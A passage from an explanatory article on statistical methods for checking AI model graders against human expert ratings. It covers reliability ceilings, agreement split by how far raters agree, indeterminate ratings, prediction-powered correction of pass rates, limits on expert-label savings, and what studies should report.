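| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

When three experts' ratings correlate 0.5 with one another, a grader whose ratings correlate 0.6 with the experts' average is about as good as a fourth expert, even though its correlation is higher. A fair test leaves out one expert at a time and compares both that expert's ratings and the grader's with the average of the rest.

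The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of noise. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) derives a ceiling without those assumptions. Dividing the variance of an item's ratings by the number of ratings estimates the noise in that item's average. If *V* is the variance of the averages across items and *E* is the mean of these noise estimates, the ceiling is √((*V* − *E*)/*V*). Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

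The square of this ceiling should predict the correlation between two panels that rate the same items. Cumlin found no public collection that people had rated twice, so the tests used speech, film and music ratings split in half. The predictions were within 0.04 of the actual correlations.

The ceiling can help explain a low correlation. An automatic scorer of speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, against a ceiling of 0.70. Noisier ratings explain part of that drop, but the scorer was also further from its ceiling on those clips.

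Dividing a correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be if the ratings had no noise. This correction doesn't show whether a panel is consistently measuring the wrong thing. Narayanan calculated ceilings for the two *SummEval* panels, whose scores are almost unrelated. For relevance, the ceiling was 0.85 for the three experts and 0.91 for the five crowdworkers, even though the crowd's scores are useless for ranking the systems. Correcting for noise raises the grader's correlation with the experts from 0.59 to 0.70, and with the crowd from 0.07 to 0.08.

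Agreement that raters reach by influencing one another also raises the formula's estimate of reliability. The *SummEval* experts saw one another's first-round scores before their second round, and their ceiling for consistency was 0.98. If they had scored independently, the ceiling might have been lower, and the grader's correlation of 0.61 would then have been closer to it.

### Separating clear cases from doubtful ones

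An overall figure can also hide where a grader goes wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, therefore split their results by how far the human raters agreed. One of their collections, MNLI, has pairs of sentences that five people each labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common label with the human majority. These are the alphas:

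| Human labels | Share of pairs (%) | Between people | Claude and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all pairs, Claude seems as good as a person because of the doubtful pairs, where people hardly agree with one another and almost any labeller would look good by comparison. For example, if two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement on it is zero, but a coin flip is certain to match one of them. When Elangovan and colleagues simulated a random labeller, it seemed to beat the human raters once enough items were doubtful.

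The gap on the clear pairs is less serious than it looks, because the researchers chose only pairs on which all the human raters agreed. Suppose all pairs were equally difficult and each person chose the right label 90% of the time. Five people would all be right on 59% of pairs, close to the actual share with full agreement, but a sixth person would match them on only 90% of those. Claude matched them on 89%. Some pairs are harder than others, so a sixth person would probably match them on more than 90% of the clear pairs, but not on all of them. Researchers could measure this by using some of the raters to sort the pairs and comparing the grader with a rater they had held back.

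Mistral Large 2's low agreement with the experts on *SummEval* is harder to attribute to disagreement among the experts. For relevance, its alpha with the experts' median score was 0.38, compared with 0.40 among the experts themselves. On the summaries where all three experts gave the same score, Mistral's alpha was still only 0.43. For coherence, it gave almost no summaries a 5, although the experts' median score was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. This difference is easy to see in a chart of the scores but not in a single correlation.

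Elangovan and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't need one correct rating per answer. It groups answers by their median human rating, then uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the spread of human ratings in each group with the spread of the grader's ratings. They recommend it as a supplement because a grader can do well on it and still be wrong about individual answers. For example, if the grader gives a 4 to an answer that every expert rated 1, that error may have little effect on the spread of its ratings across the group.

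### When more than one rating is defensible

A single rater may also think that two verdicts are reasonable. For example, if an answer about blood pressure leaves out a blood test that some patients need, a doctor asked whether the answer is complete could defend either "yes" or "no", depending on what "complete" means. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that making raters choose one option loses information that researchers can't recover afterwards.

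Suppose half of a panel rates an answer "complete" and half rates it "incomplete". Each rater may be sure of their verdict, or each may find both verdicts reasonable and pick one at random. The votes are the same either way, but half the raters would accept "incomplete" in the first case and all of them would in the second. Someone who wants to catch every answer that could reasonably count as incomplete needs to know which case it is.

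Forced choices can also make a good grader seem less accurate than it is. If experts usually choose "no" when they find both options reasonable, and a grader usually chooses "yes", they will often disagree even though they interpret the answers in the same way. A grader that happens to break ties as the experts do will get a better score.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They compared forced choices, in which raters pick one option, with response sets, in which raters select every option they find reasonable. In a task about toxic online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh with forced choices. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude was 30% less consistent with human decisions. That was among the largest differences they found, so the choice of method will usually matter less.

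They also found the Jensen-Shannon measure unreliable in such cases, because it also relied on forced choices. Researchers can avoid the problem by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This should help most with broad judgements such as safety or completeness, and least with criteria that state an exact value.

### Correcting many model ratings with a few expert ones

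Once researchers know how a grader's ratings differ from the experts', they can correct for the difference. Suppose that a grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers. Experts rate a random sample of 100 of those answers and pass 62%, while the grader passes 72% of the same 100. The grader is therefore too lenient by about ten points, and the corrected pass rate is

70% + (62% − 72%) = 60%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a version in which the first average covers only the answers that experts haven't rated. Here that is 69.8% of 900 answers, so the estimate becomes 59.8%. With *N* answers rated only by the grader and *n* rated by both, the variance of the estimate is

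Var(*g*)/*N* + Var(*g* − *s*)/*n*,

where *g* is the grader's verdict and *s* the expert's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Adding more model ratings shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how often the grader and the experts differ on individual answers, which the pass rates alone don't show:

| On the 100 shared answers | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes, experts fail | 12 | 24 |
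| Grader fails, experts pass | 2 | 14 |
| Margin of error after correction (points) | 7.7 | 12.3 |

Both graders pass 72 of the 100 answers, so the correction is ten points for each. The 100 expert ratings alone would give a margin of error of 9.5 points. Grader A makes the estimate as precise as if the experts had rated about 154 answers, but Grader B makes it less precise than the expert ratings alone. To prevent this, researchers can take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' own pass rate, giving the corrected estimate less weight when the grader follows the experts poorly.

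Another approach uses the grader's error rates. Grader A passed 60 of the 62 answers that experts passed, so its sensitivity is 0.968. It failed 26 of the 38 that experts failed, so its specificity is 0.684. If the true pass rate is *b*, the grader should pass *b* × 0.968 + (1 − *b*) × 0.316 of all the answers. Setting this equal to its observed pass rate of 70% gives a *b* of about 59%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses this correction, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the full set of answers and the expert sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows the error rates to differ between kinds of answer.

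A correction estimated for one model may be wrong for another. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a grader marks yes-or-no questions by its own answers. If every model it grades gets all the questions right that the grader does, plus some others, each extra right answer differs from the grader's and counts as a mistake, so the best model ranks last. With four options per question, the ranking doesn't have to reverse completely, but it can still change a lot. Llama 3 70B got 79% of the questions right on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

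### How much expert work can this save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the savings. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts', *n* expert ratings can do the work of at most

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

ratings, however many answers the grader rates. For grader A, ρ² is about 0.50, so 100 expert ratings could never be worth more than about 200.

They also show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. Suppose a new model gets 90% of its answers right and a grader agrees with the experts on 90%. If the grader catches every wrong answer but also fails a ninth of the right ones, ρ² is 0.44 and 100 ratings are worth at most 180. A grader that passes everything also agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its ratings are useless for the correction, so a high agreement rate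 doesn't guarantee any saving.

The proof assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that experts rate a random sample of answers, and that the method gives the correct estimate on average. The researchers extended the factor-of-two limit to graders that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. In their tests with pass-or-fail verdicts, the number of expert ratings needed fell by less than a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the reduction was often far smaller.

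The limit is higher when grading is easier than answering. If the grader makes only a fraction *f* of the tested model's mistakes, the limit becomes 2/*f*, so a grader that makes half as many mistakes would allow a factor of four. A reference answer can make grading easier in this way. When GPT-4o graded answers to the Korean fire-safety questions against the official replies, the ρ² between its verdicts and people's was about 0.57, so adding its verdicts could make 100 human ratings as informative as up to about 230 without them. This would be a useful saving, but people would still have to rate a sample of every new model's answers.

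### Which answers should experts see?

Experts' time may be better used if they rate only the answers that a model grader is uncertain about. But a grader can be uncertain either because it can't predict how experts would rate an answer or because it correctly predicts that they would disagree with each other. Another expert rating helps in the first case but adds little in the second.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates disagreement among experts from a lack of ratings by treating a grader's prediction as a number of imaginary ratings. Suppose the grader predicts an even split between "pass" and "fail", and past data show its predictions are worth about five ratings. If ten doctors have voted eight to two for a pass, the combined estimate is (2.5 + 8)/15 = 70%. If no doctor has voted, the estimate is 50% and rests on only the five imaginary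 ratings, so new ratings could change it much more. If ten doctors have split five to five, the estimate is also 50%, but an eleventh vote would hardly move it.

Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people for whether one follows from the other. The grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how the labels would divide, and the method had between zero and ten human labels per pair to work with. Different rules then chose a tenth of the pairs to receive another label:

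| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Where the method knows least about people's views | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Targeting ignorance removed 83% more error than targeting total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, probably because the grader was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs. Targeting ignorance may be more useful when a grader knows some subjects much better than others, but Lail couldn't test this on existing data.

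A grader's stated confidence may be no guide to its accuracy. In another experiment, the same model predicted rolls of weighted three-sided dice. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and 0.4 when it had a weak hint, but its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

Experts can also refer reasonable disagreements to a larger group of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at Forum AI, a company that builds graders from expert judgements. The larger group takes a majority vote if it can't agree, so every case gets a label, but the label alone doesn't show how close the vote was.

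Answers chosen for their difficulty aren't a random sample, so researchers can't use them alone to correct a model grader's pass rate. Suppose the grader's pass rate is 20 percentage points too high on the 200 answers it is unsure about and five points too high on the other 800. Its overall pass rate is eight points too high, but experts who rated only the uncertain answers would estimate the error at 20 points. Researchers should have experts rate random samples from both groups, then weight the results by the size of each group.

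### What a study should report

The reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues includes details of the graders, the number of items, how the researchers created the grading criteria, and measures of uncertainty. A study that compares experts with a model grader should use the same statistic for both. Goldfarb and colleagues calculate alpha for both while developing their graders, but their headline results for neutrality are an alpha of 0.72 between experts and an F1 of 0.86 for the grader against the experts' consensus. Those figures don't show whether the grader agreed with the consensus better than the experts agreed with each other.

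The right number of ratings per answer depends on the purpose of the study. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* finds that the usual one to five raters are often too few to capture natural disagreement. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for reliable significance tests with many common metrics. For estimating an average score, however, rating more answers usually helps more than adding raters per answer, because verdicts on the same answer tend to be correlated. A study with only one rating per answer can't measure how much the experts agree, so at least part of the sample needs several ratings per answer.

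A full report on grader A would state who the experts were, how many rated each of the 100 answers, whether they saw one another's ratings, and how the researchers chose the sample. It would give the experts' agreement with one another and the grader's agreement with each expert, both as kappas, and the corrected pass rate of 60% with its margin of about eight points. Publishing the individual ratings would let others recalculate these figures. Reporting only "86% agreement with experts" would be accurate, but it would leave out that the grader passed 12 of the 38 answers the experts failed.
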